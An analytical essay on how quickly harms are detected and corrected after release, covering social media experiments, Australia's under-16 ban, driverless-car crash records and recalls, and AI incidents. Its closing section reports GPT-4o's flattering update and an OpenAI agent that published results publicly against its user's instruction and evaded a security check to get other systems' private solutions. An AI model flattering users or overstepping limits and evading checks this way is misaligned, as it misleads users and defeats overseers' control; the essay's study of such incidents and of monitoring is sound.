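Researchers studying modern social media had to persuade people to give it up. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) asked 2,844 Facebook users how much money they would want to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the November 2018 American midterm elections. Among those who would accept $102, they paid a randomly chosen group to deactivate and checked that the accounts stayed inactive.

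The people who left Facebook gained about an hour a day and spent more time watching television alone and seeing friends and family. Their wellbeing improved by about 0.09 standard deviations. They knew less about the news and held less polarised political views. They also used Facebook less after the payments ended.

The participants knew which group they were in, so some may have reported the improvement they thought the researchers expected. The experiment also left out light users and anyone who wanted more than $102 to deactivate Facebook. The people who wanted more may have been the ones Facebook benefited most.

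A larger experiment came before the presidential election of 2020, in partnership with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. It had over 35,000 participants, Northeastern University's *Taking a break from Facebook and Instagram can boost emotional well-being* reports. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*, compared people who left for six weeks with people who left for only the first of those weeks. Leaving Facebook improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations, and leaving Instagram by 0.041. That is about 22 and 15 per cent of the effect of an average psychological intervention. (The university's article gives these percentages in the reverse order, which does not fit the effect sizes.)

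Exploratory analysis suggested that the Facebook effect came mainly from people over 35 and the Instagram effect from women under 25. Splitting a sample into subgroups produces some patterns by chance, so both findings need to be replicated. Leaving Facebook may also help people more than usual in the weeks before a bitter election.

### Changing the feed

Other teams working with Meta in 2020 left people on the platforms and changed what they saw. In a study published in 2023, Andrew Guess and colleagues replaced the usual algorithmically ranked feed with one that showed the newest posts first. Over three months, people with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political content and more untrustworthy content, but their political attitudes and polarisation did not detectably change. In a second experiment, removing reshared posts from the feed reduced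 people's knowledge of the news but did not change their opinions. In a third, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues cut posts from like-minded sources by about a third for some 23,000 Facebook users and found no change in any of eight measures of political attitudes.

These experiments concerned politics, so they cannot show whether feeds affect mental health. Their null results also apply more narrowly than they first appeared to. In 2024 Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues pointed out that Meta had introduced emergency measures against misinformation during the experiment, around the time of the election. The ordinary feed in the comparison group therefore contained less misinformation than usual, which would hide some of the harm an algorithm normally does.

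Outsiders could run these tests only because Meta let them, 16 years after Facebook's launch. In 2024, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues worked without a platform's cooperation, using a browser extension that reordered the feeds of about 1,250 volunteers on X. After ten days with fewer hostile partisan posts, people felt about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale. Changing a feed can evidently affect political feelings, at least briefly, when the change targets the most hostile posts.

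### The dispute over adolescents

The psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Jean Twenge blame social media and smartphones for much of the decline in adolescent mental health. Depression and self-harm rose sharply in several countries from about 2012, especially among girls, as smartphones spread. Haidt argues in *The Anxious Generation* (2024) that smartphones took time from sleep and play and exposed girls in particular to constant comparison with others.

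Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski reached a very different view in 2019 after analysing surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents. They found that digital technology use accounted for at most 0.4 per cent of the variation in wellbeing, and noted that eating potatoes had a comparable association. Twenge and Haidt replied that the analysis combined social media with television and games, and girls with boys, and that the link is several times stronger for girls on social media. The psychologist Candice Odgers reviewed Haidt's book in *Nature* and argued that the evidence does not support a large causal effect, and that young people who already have problems often use the platforms more or differently.

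The figures conflict less than the conclusions people draw from them. If half of a population is on Facebook, and being on it worsens mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, Facebook accounts for less than 0.2 per cent of the variation between people. The college-launch result, which Haidt cites as evidence of serious harm, is therefore within the range that Orben and Przybylski considered trivial. An effect that explains so little of the variation can still mean 200 more depressed students in a university of 10,000.

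A small average effect can also result from a large harm to a minority. The average would be the same 0.085 if a tenth of students got worse by 0.85 standard deviations and the rest did not change. Orben herself has found evidence that young people are more sensitive to social media at certain ages. In British data that she and colleagues published in 2022, heavier social media use predicted lower life satisfaction a year later among girls aged 11 to 13 and boys aged 14 and 15.

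Researchers still disagree about what the experiments show when pooled. Christopher Ferguson combined 27 of them in 2024 and found an average effect size of about 0.09, which he could not distinguish from zero. Haidt and his colleague Zach Rausch objected that he had mixed breaks of a day with breaks of several weeks, since someone who quits for a day may mostly feel the loss of a habit. When they separated the studies by length of break, the longer breaks tended to help. Their objection is reasonable, but they chose this division after seeing the results, which makes their finding weaker evidence.

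The large deactivation experiments support a modest average harm to adults, but none included children, so they don't show whether the harm to 12-year-olds is larger. The case for big effects on young adolescents rests mostly on correlations and trends, and Bilston, Brown and colleagues (2026) note in *Planned Social Media Ban and Depression and Anxiety in Adolescents* that reviews of the reviews have found only small associations.

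### Why testing individuals can miss harm to groups

A teenager who quits Instagram on her own still has friends who use it. They may arrange parties there without her, and they still compare their looks and talk about what they saw. An experiment that pays her to quit measures the effect of her own use while everyone else stays online. The college-launch study measured what happened when Facebook reached a whole community, which Braghieri and colleagues count among its main advantages.

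In a hypothetical case, a student's own use lowers her wellbeing by 0.04 standard deviations, her friends' use lowers it by another 0.06, and being the only one offline would lower it by 0.03. If she alone quits, she gains 0.01, and an experimenter would probably detect no effect. If the whole group had never joined, each member would be better off by 0.10. An experiment on individuals can also overstate the group's gain, because a group that loses its platform may lose an easy way to meet and organise.

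Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues found signs of such a trap when they surveyed American college students in 2023. The students wanted an average of $59 to give up TikTok for four weeks if their peers stayed on it, but would have paid $28 for everyone, including themselves, to leave. Many people use a product they would prefer nobody had, which supports Larouche and Yu's doubts about treating adoption as approval.

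To test for group effects, researchers have to randomise whole groups. *Adolescent perspectives on potential social media restrictions for under 16s* (Lightfoot and Lewer, 2026) announced one such study, the IRL Trial in Bradford, England, for September 2026. It randomly assigns entire school year groups to limits on social media, so that most of a pupil's friends face the same limits. The results of a shorter British government trial suggest why shared limits matter. Teenagers reported better health under restrictions, but those who relied on Snapchat to reach their friends felt the most cut off, according to EMARKETER's *Teen social media restrictions improved health despite social tradeoffs*.

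### Australia's minimum age of 16

On 10 December 2025 Australia became the first country to require social media platforms to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from holding accounts. China had already limited minors' time online. The Australian requirement took effect across the whole country at once and covers ten platforms, including Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube. Companies can be fined up to A$49.5 million, but children and parents face no penalty.

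The official evaluation, the eSafety Commissioner's *Early days, early insights* (2026), followed 803 children aged 10 to 15 from just before the law took effect to about three months after.

| | Before the law | Three months after |
|---|---|---|
| Children with an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Children who used a restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
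| Children who thought most people their age used social media | 85.1% | 74.0% |
| Parents unaware that their child had used social media in the past four weeks | 23.3% | 33.3% |

Most children who still had an account did not need clever workarounds to keep it. Half said the platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age, and 18 per cent said it had guessed their age wrongly. More than a third had listed their age as 16 or over. Children also used messaging services and online games more often.

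The evaluators found no change in sleep quality, self-esteem, distress or wellbeing. This is very weak evidence on whether social media is harmful, because so few children stopped using it. Leaving Facebook improved adults' wellbeing by 0.06 standard deviations in 2020. If leaving social media did the same for children and 4.4 per cent of them left, average wellbeing would rise by less than 0.003 standard deviations, too little for a survey of 803 children to detect. The evaluation also has no comparison group, so even a real improvement might have been due to the summer holidays.

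Barnes, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing early effects of Australia’s Social Media Minimum Age Act*, compared teenagers just under 16 with those just over it. The two groups should be very similar apart from the law's age limit, so a sudden difference in social media use at the sixteenth birthday would probably be due to the law. The study found no clear difference among 408 teenagers. More than 85 per cent of the under-16s still used restricted platforms, and 15 to 19 per cent reported using a fake account.

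The study could easily have missed a moderate effect, because Barnes and colleagues chose a sample size to detect a gap of 45 percentage points in daily use. Daily use fell from 78 to 69 per cent among 14- and 15-year-olds and rose from 80 to 89 per cent among those over 16. The design is also poor at detecting peer effects, because people on either side of their sixteenth birthday are often friends.

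Later evidence also suggests weak compliance with the ban. Xinhua's *Australian teens report little change in social media use after under-16 ban* (2026) describes a study of 136 teenagers aged 14 and 15, of whom 105 had kept or created an account. Their daily use in July 2026 was similar to that of a group surveyed in February 2024. By June the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, was complaining that the ban was too easy to avoid, according to the South China Morning Post's *Australia PM* (2026).

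The law could still help children who have not started using social media. *Delaying children's first use of social media may protect mental health* (Gilbert, 2026) reports research at the University of New South Wales which suggests that the age of first use may matter as much as restricting access. If so, any benefit would appear mainly among today's younger children, some years from now. Britain announced a similar ban in June 2026 without waiting for such results. Neither law is a verified correction, and nobody yet knows whether either responds to a false alarm.

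### A detection lag of about 15 years

The earliest randomised studies of Facebook were far too small to find effects of this size. An appendix to *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* lists one from 2011 in which 63 students looked at either their Facebook profile or a mirror for three minutes. Those who looked at their profile had higher self-esteem afterwards. An experiment of that size can reliably detect only differences of about 0.7 standard deviations or more, which is eight times the effect of Facebook's arrival at a college. Detecting an effect of 0.06 standard deviations takes nearly 9,000 people, unless the researchers can use earlier measurements to reduce the noise.

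| Study | Exposure it measures | Results public | Time since Facebook's launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midterm deactivation (Allcott and colleagues) | Autumn 2018 | January 2019 | 15 years |
| College launch (Braghieri and colleagues) | 2004 to 2006 | July 2022 | 18 years |
| 2020 deactivation (Allcott and colleagues) | Autumn 2020 | April 2025 | 21 years |

Facebook had more than 2 billion users by the time of the first large experiment. If that experiment counts as the first credible warning, the detection lag was almost 15 years. The lag was shorter if correlations count, or if Meta's internal research does, which by 2019 had linked Instagram to worse body image in some teenage girls. More than 20 years after Facebook's launch, there is still no causal evidence for young adolescents on the scale of the adult experiments.

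Part of this delay was avoidable. The health survey that Braghieri and colleagues used had collected all the relevant responses by spring 2008, and an internet archive held most of the launch dates, so a researcher could have done much of the analysis 14 years earlier, when Facebook had about 100 million users. Facebook could also have made the analysis easier by admitting colleges in random order, which would have cost it little and turned its launch into an experiment.

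That opportunity ended in September 2006, when anyone aged 13 or over could join. Within a few years, the young people who stayed off social media were too unusual to compare with everyone else. Australia had the same difficulty in 2025, when 96 per cent of its 10- to 15-year-olds already used social media, according to the editorial *Legislation on young people's social media use requires evidence-based decisions* (2026). Researchers have since had to create comparison groups by paying people to leave. These experiments measure the effect of quitting after years of use, among friends who have not quit. Parents and regulators most need to know the effect of never having started, but universal release left researchers almost nobody to study who never had.

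## Crash counts and recalls of driverless cars

Companies have introduced driverless cars a few cities at a time, so researchers can compare them with human drivers on the same streets. Crashes are also easier to date than a decline in mood, and the cars' sensors usually record them.

### Sale without approval, then compulsory reports

No federal agency in the United States approves a new car before sale. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, which mostly concern equipment such as brakes and airbags. If a vehicle turns out to have a safety defect, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can investigate and order a recall. States may add conditions, and California requires companies to get permits before they test driverless cars or carry passengers in them. China also requires such permits, and many other countries apply United Nations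 rules that require approval before sale.

Until 2021, NHTSA often learned of crashes from complaints or the news. Its Standing General Order of June 2021 requires companies to report crashes in which an automated driving system was in use at the time or shortly before. The order covers crashes with far less damage than would lead most people to call the police. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, counted 2,450 distinct crashes on public roads in the reports up to August 2026. Companies do not have to report their mileage, so the reports alone are not enough to calculate a crash rate.

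Driverless cars seldom have to go to a garage for a recall. The company reports the defect to NHTSA and installs new software remotely, sometimes before it files the report. Waymo, the Alphabet subsidiary that runs the country's largest driverless taxi service, owns all its cars, so it has no other owners to contact.

### Waymo's figures

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver at the wheel, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo publishes its crash rates alongside a benchmark for human drivers in the same places.

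| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag inflated in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |

The first row represents about three crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. Three is a small number, but even the upper end of its 95 per cent confidence interval, about nine, is less than a sixth of 58.

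Waymo calculates the benchmark by dividing the number of cars in police-reported crashes by the miles people drove, using state records for the counties where it operates. It includes only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways. It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its own cars drive most, because crash rates vary between neighbourhoods.

Waymo counts crashed cars because counting crashes would make human drivers look safer than they are. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. When a Waymo crashes, the other car usually belongs to someone else, so Waymo's rate is comparable only to the number of crashed cars per mile for human drivers.

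Many crashes go unreported, so Waymo raises its injury benchmark for human drivers, using a federal estimate that police records miss 32 per cent of injury crashes. Without that adjustment, the benchmark would be about 2.56 and Waymo's advantage would shrink from 82 to 74 per cent. Waymo does not adjust the benchmarks for serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably makes human drivers look safer than they are in those comparisons.

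Other choices could favour Waymo. The company selected the measures, and its researchers wrote most of the papers behind them, although journals reviewed the papers and anyone can download the data. Waymo uses police reports to confirm serious injuries and lists a case as unknown until it has the report, so the count of three serious crashes could rise, though six would still be about 90 per cent below the benchmark. The comparison also omits freeways, where Waymo has driven relatively little. Freeways account for 22 per cent of human drivers' police-reported crashes, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

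Driverless taxis also spend much of their time empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. Jang found nobody inside the car in about half of driverless crashes. Among crashes above a minimum severity, 28 per cent of the driverless ones injured someone, compared with 66 per cent of those involving human drivers. When Jang counted only occupied driverless cars, the figure rose to 44 per cent, so empty cars accounted for about two-fifths of the gap. Waymo has a good answer, which is that its airbags inflate whether or not anyone is inside, and that airbag crashes show the same 82 per cent reduction.

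### Independent checks

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, carried out the most useful outside study. Its researchers read the companies' crash reports and judged that an ordinary person would have reported 22 per cent of the 736 crashes to the police (Carrier Management, 2026). Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles. People driving in the same places and years had 900,509 in 222 billion miles, so Waymo's rate was 68 per cent lower. The study also found 81 per cent fewer injury crashes (ConsumerAffairs, 2026), close to Waymo's own figure of 82 per cent.

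Collision Repair Mag reported that Waymo's rate was 76 per cent lower in Phoenix, 71 per cent lower in Los Angeles and 35 per cent lower in San Francisco, but 4 per cent higher in Austin. The Austin result means very little, because Waymo had driven only about 555,000 miles there, a distance over which human drivers would have had perhaps two crashes. In San Francisco, Waymo reports 90 per cent fewer injury crashes. The two San Francisco figures measure different things, and Waymo may avoid severe crashes much better than minor ones, but the gap between them is still a reason not to rely on any single percentage.

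IIHS chose its own methods but depended on Waymo for the mileage and on the companies for descriptions of the crashes. Jang's work suggests that those descriptions can mislead. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the driverless car had struck the other vehicle, but a language model given only the companies' descriptions identified this in 7 of them. The descriptions also often omit facts that the companies enter elsewhere on the form. The form listed a police force for 512 crashes, but at least 237 of their descriptions did not mention the police. Researchers who rely on the descriptions may therefore count too few reportable crashes and overstate how safe the cars are.

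Jang used the points of contact instead and found that in the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars struck another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle struck them. For human drivers, the two numbers are equal. Rear-end crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes.

Insurance claims provide a check that does not depend on police records. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study by the insurer Swiss Re, done with Waymo, which found that over 25.3 million miles Waymo's cars led to 88 per cent fewer property damage claims and 92 per cent fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers did.

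Together these studies are strong evidence that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers do on city streets, but this finding does not extend to its competitors. IIHS judged 50 of Cruise's crashes and 10 of Zoox's to be reportable, but could not calculate a crash rate for either company because it lacked their mileage.

### Why nobody could prove it beforehand

Nearly all this evidence comes from cars that were already carrying passengers. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, explained why test driving could not have provided it.

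If a car has fatal crashes at a rate of r per mile, its chance of having none in n miles is e^(−rn). Testers who see no fatal crash in n miles can rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, any rate for which that chance is below 5 per cent. Setting e^(−rn) equal to 0.05 gives rn ≈ 3, so they can rule out rates above about 3/n per mile.

Kalra and Paddock used an American death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show that a driverless car is at least that safe, testers would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Measuring the rate to within 20 per cent would take about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate, which the same fleet would need 400 years to drive. The human rate has since varied between about 1.1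 and 1.4, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026), but this variation makes little difference to the argument.

Waymo drove about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, so it could now drive 275 million in less than a year and a half, but only because it has thousands of cars in service. Waymo does not pass the test even with its 271.3 million miles, because people have died in crashes involving its cars. In one, in January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and one person was killed. That death counts even though Waymo was not to blame, because the human death rate also includes crashes in which drivers were not to blame. Waymo says it has driven too few miles to report deaths separately.

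Waymo also keeps changing its software. In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, the safety engineer Koopman objects that most of Waymo's miles were driven on older versions, so they are weak evidence about the current one. Waymo introduced one version widely in mid-September 2025 and replaced it about two months later. Waymo was then driving two million miles a week, so that version covered about 18 million miles. Even with no deaths, that distance would rule out only a death rate more than about 15 times that of human drivers.

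A strict rule requiring proof that a driverless car kills fewer people than human drivers do would therefore keep all driverless cars off the road, including one that would save thousands of lives. Testing for less severe harms takes far fewer miles. At the benchmark rate for serious-injury crashes, 14 million miles without such a crash would be enough to show that a car does better than human drivers, and the fleet of 100 cars could drive that in about eight months. A regulator could reasonably ask for this evidence from a small staged release before allowing a large one. The regulator would still have to assume that a car that causes few serious injuries also causes few deaths.

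Waymo prepares a safety case for each release, based partly on simulation. In one study, its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with Waymo's software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. Because the study reconstructed crashes caused by human mistakes, it could not reveal mistakes that only software would make.

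Waymo also cites a later RAND study, which found that releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers prevents more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. That argument is persuasive once a company knows its cars are slightly safer, but Kalra and Paddock showed that a company can't establish this before release by counting deaths.

### Waymo and stopped school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing the road. On 20 August 2025, Waymo released software that changed how its cars predicted the behaviour of other road users. Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that some cars then slowed or stopped for a bus, wrongly calculated that they were in its way, and drove on while its lights were still flashing.

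Waymo's monitoring found the first known case on 22 September. On the same day, a Waymo in Atlanta drove around a stopped school bus near children getting off. According to Wessling (2025), in *Waymo recalls robotaxi software after school bus safety failures*, a local television station broadcast a video of the incident. NHTSA opened an inquiry on 17 October. In *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), NHTSA cites media reports as the reason and says earlier incidents are likely because Waymo was driving so many miles.

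Waymo's engineers traced the fault in October. A company committee approved a repair on 30 October, and Waymo installed it in all 3,067 cars between 5 and 17 November.

Waymo told the Austin school district on 5 November that the updates were in place. On 20 November, the district's lawyer wrote that five more Waymos had illegally passed its buses since then. The lawyer demanded that Waymo stop driving in Austin from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee its cars would obey the law, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Waymo refused. Four days later, Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, asked Waymo on NHTSA's behalf whether it would pause at those times and whether it planned a recall.

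Waymo decided on 2 December to issue a recall and filed it on 10 December, when every affected car already had the new software. The company said it believed its cars now did better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

Some of the five November incidents may have involved cars that had not yet been repaired, but the later incidents all involved repaired cars. In early December, the district lent Waymo seven buses and a car park for a four-hour test, and more violations followed. By mid-January 2026, Austin had counted 24 violations, up from 19 in November.

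One of these, on 12 January, had a different cause. A Waymo stopped for a bus and prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to say whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered no, and the car drove past. The National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), adds that five other vehicles passed the same bus. Koopman had already complained that Waymo's explanation did not fit the videos, many of which showed cars that never visibly slowed down. Waymo seems to have fixed one fault while others kept causing the same violation.

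The NTSB added a 25 March incident to its Waymo investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*. On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo cars to examine whether a recall had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after 17 November 2025, when Waymo said the repair was complete. Waymo replied that it had greatly improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and had "received no citations since March", according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

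The detection lag was about a week, from the widespread release to the first known case. The response lag was 56 days if the November repair counts as the correction, but that repair has not been verified as a fix. If later changes solved the problem after the March incident, the response took at least six months.

The repair could have reduced incidents despite NHTSA's finding, because incidents had only about two months to accumulate before it and much longer afterward. If there were 20 incidents in the two months before the repair and 25 in the ten months after, most would have followed the repair, but the monthly rate would have fallen by three-quarters. Waymo's reply is also inconclusive, since schools close for much of the summer and a car that passes a bus without a camera is unlikely to receive a citation.

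Koopman argues that Waymo should have kept its cars away from stopped school buses until it had proved the cars were safe. He estimates that Waymo had about 200 cars in Austin, so 24 violations is a far higher rate per car than the roughly 1 per cent he estimates for human drivers. That comparison is unfair to Waymo because a taxi spends far more of the day on the road than a private car, but his proposal doesn't depend on it. A pause at school times would have stopped Waymo's service for about eight hours a day in one city, and would have protected children while engineers worked on the fault. Some risk would have remained, because some passengers would have travelled with human drivers, who also pass stopped school buses.

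### Closed ramps and construction zones

In April and May 2026, Waymo's cars in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones. The company temporarily restricted where the cars could go, then recalled nearly 3,900 of them, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*, published on 18 June. The recall came at most two and a half months after the first incident, and the restriction reduced the danger sooner.

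Waymo thus did for construction zones something close to what it had refused to do for school buses. Its comparison with human drivers also leaves out freeways, so the safety record on city streets revealed little about this fault.

### Uber, Cruise and Tesla

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she wheeled a bicycle across a street in Tempe, Arizona. According to the NTSB's 2019 report, the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. Each time, it discarded the record of her movements, so it could not predict her path. Uber had also programmed a one-second delay before emergency braking to prevent unnecessary stops. The company relied on the employee in the driver's seat to intervene, but she was looking at her phone.

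Five days before Herzberg's death, Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's self-driving programme, warned executives by email that its cars were being damaged almost every other day. The NTSB later counted 37 earlier crashes of Uber test cars in self-driving mode, most of them caused by other drivers. No federal order required Uber to report them at the time. Uber stopped its tests the day after Herzberg died, resumed them on a small scale that December, and sold the division in 2020.

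Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, had a California permit to carry passengers without a driver. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which also hit her. The car stopped, then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise's staff knew about the dragging by the next morning, when they met regulators. They played a video but did not mention the dragging, and California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it saw only the part before the car moved again. Cruise later hired a law firm, which blamed connection problems for some of the failed video presentations and poor judgement for the staff's failure to mention the dragging.

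The department obtained the full video on 13 October and suspended Cruise's permits 11 days later, on 24 October. Cruise's silence therefore accounted for half of the 22 days between the crash and the suspension. In November, Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how they behaved after a crash. It had also left the dragging out of its first reports under the standing order, and in 2024 it agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million for the omission. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024.

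Tesla released Autopilot in October 2015. It steers, brakes and accelerates, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over, so its record is about driver assistance rather than driverless cars. On 7 May 2016, Joshua Brown became the first person known to have died in the United States while using it, when his car drove under a lorry crossing a Florida highway.

NHTSA closed its investigation in January 2017 without finding a defect. It reported that crashes had fallen by almost 40 per cent after Tesla installed Autopilot's steering feature. A small consultancy, Quality Control Systems, sued for the data and showed in 2019 that most of the cars lacked complete mileage records. Among those with complete records, the crash rate had risen. The NTSB recommended in September 2017 that carmakers restrict such systems to suitable roads and monitor drivers' attention better, but it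 can't order them to comply.

NHTSA opened a new inquiry into Tesla's Autopilot in August 2021, after a series of crashes into parked emergency vehicles. On 12 December 2023, Tesla recalled more than two million cars, though it disagreed with the agency's analysis. The remedy was a software update with more prominent warnings to inattentive drivers. In April 2024, NHTSA linked Autopilot to at least 13 fatal crashes in which drivers' misuse had played a part. It also opened a query into the recall because cars with the update had kept crashing, and because drivers had to switch on part of the remedy themselves and could easily switch it off.

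| | Waymo and school buses | Uber | Cruise | Tesla Autopilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First exposure | Mid-September 2025, after a release on 20 August | September 2016 | February 2022, when public rides began | October 2015 |
| First credible warning | 22 September 2025 | 13 March 2018, inside the company | 2 October 2023 | 7 May 2016 |
| Acknowledgement | 30 October 2025 | 19 March 2018 | 24 October 2023, by the state | December 2023 |
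| Correction | 17 November 2025: software | 19 March 2018: tests stopped | 24 October 2023: permits suspended | December 2023: software |
| Response lag | 56 days | 6 days | 22 days | 7 years 7 months |
| Verified correction | None by November 2026 | None: programme sold | None: taxi service ended | None when NHTSA opened its query in April 2024 |

Uber's short response lag is misleading because the company acted only after a death. The lag would be longer if any of the 37 earlier crashes counted as a warning. Tesla's lag is very long, partly because Autopilot's harm came from software combined with inattentive drivers. Tesla could blame each crash on the driver, who had agreed to pay attention, and it took years of similar crashes to establish that inattention was a predictable result of the design.

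### How the faults came to light

NHTSA's standing order on crash reporting works well for collisions. In 2024 the agency used companies' own reports to examine why Waymo's cars were hitting stationary objects, according to its record of opening the inquiry. In January 2026 a Waymo struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, and NHTSA says the company filed its compulsory report by 28 January.

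Illegally passing a school bus usually doesn't cause a crash, so the order did not require Waymo to report these incidents. Waymo's monitoring had found the first case, but NHTSA acted because of a television report. In Austin, the evidence came from cameras that the school district had installed on all 519 of its buses in 2024 to catch human drivers, who were illegally passing the buses at least 10,000 times a year. A district without cameras would have had little evidence for a complaint, even if Waymo's cars passed its buses illegally just as often.

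Recorded data let investigators reconstruct events that witnesses missed or companies described selectively, as in the Uber and Cruise crashes. But NHTSA found in 2024 that Tesla usually received data from a crash only if an airbag or similar device had deployed. Airbags deploy in fewer than a fifth of police-reported crashes in the United States, so neither Tesla nor the regulator could know how often cars crashed while using Autopilot.

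Distance driven is the most important missing number. IIHS wants a national system for reporting both crashes and mileage, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported, because its researchers could calculate a crash rate only for the company that volunteered its mileage. NHTSA's summary of its latest query also marks the total number of school bus incidents as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny, so outsiders can't tell whether violations became rarer after the repair.

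## Incident records of AI systems

American regulators require driverless-car companies to report crashes, but developers of chatbots and AI agents (models that carry out tasks by operating other software) mostly decide for themselves which failures to publish. The public record therefore consists largely of incidents that a developer disclosed, a victim noticed or a journalist uncovered. Several of these incidents have exact dates, so readers can check the labs' claim that releasing each system teaches them how to make the next one safer.

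### The flattering update to GPT-4o

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, then its main chat model, to ChatGPT users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, reinforced their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April the company could see the problem. That night it changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. The detection lag was three days and the response lag no more than two.

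OpenAI could act this fast because the model runs on computers it controls, much as Waymo can repair its whole fleet remotely. But many people had already used the new version. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and the update had reached all of them within two days.

The fault arose in reinforcement learning. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people tend to approve of answers that agree with them. Together with other changes that had each looked beneficial alone, the new reward weakened the effect of the main reward, which had limited flattery.

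OpenAI's usual tests of the update gave good results, but none measured flattery. A small group of users who tried it liked it, though some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI launched the update anyway because of the users' ratings, and later called this the wrong decision.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company's published specification for its models already had a section against flattery. OpenAI had therefore identified the harm but failed to test for it, so the episode is weak evidence that only a release could have revealed the problem. The small trial was a staged release, and it failed because OpenAI measured user approval, which flattery can raise.

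OpenAI then added tests for flattery. It promised to block launches over bad behaviour even when the measurements looked good, and to offer some updates to volunteers first. When it launched GPT-5 that August, it reported that flattering replies had fallen from 14.5 per cent with GPT-4o to under 6 per cent on a test designed to provoke them. OpenAI had withdrawn the worst version within days, but it took more than three months to replace the older one with a model that flattered people much less.

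### A long-running model inside OpenAI

In 2026, OpenAI's staff used a model built to work alone for long periods and found failures that came mostly from its persistence. Earlier models had stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying. In one case, it published its results on a public website, although its user had told it to report them only inside the company. In another, it evaded a security check while trying to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem.

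OpenAI quickly took down the published results, but other people had already read them. Six later record-setting entries in the same public contest cited the model's method, including one by a model from Anthropic. No harm came of it because the method was only a better way to train small language models, but dangerous information would have been no easier to recall.

Each step the model took could look acceptable by itself, so OpenAI built a monitor that examines the whole sequence and can pause the work. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and OpenAI judged what they missed to be of low severity. It reported no serious evasion in the several weeks after it restored access. This is reasonable evidence that the known problems became rarer, but weaker evidence about new ones, because OpenAI designed the safeguards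 around the same kinds of incident it replayed.

OpenAI sees the episode as support for iterative deployment because no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything a model will do. A critic can accept this and still want access to stay restricted, since OpenAI wrote that it could find and fix the problems because use was limited and monitored. If its tests can miss failures this serious, passing them is a poor reason to give a model to millions of people.

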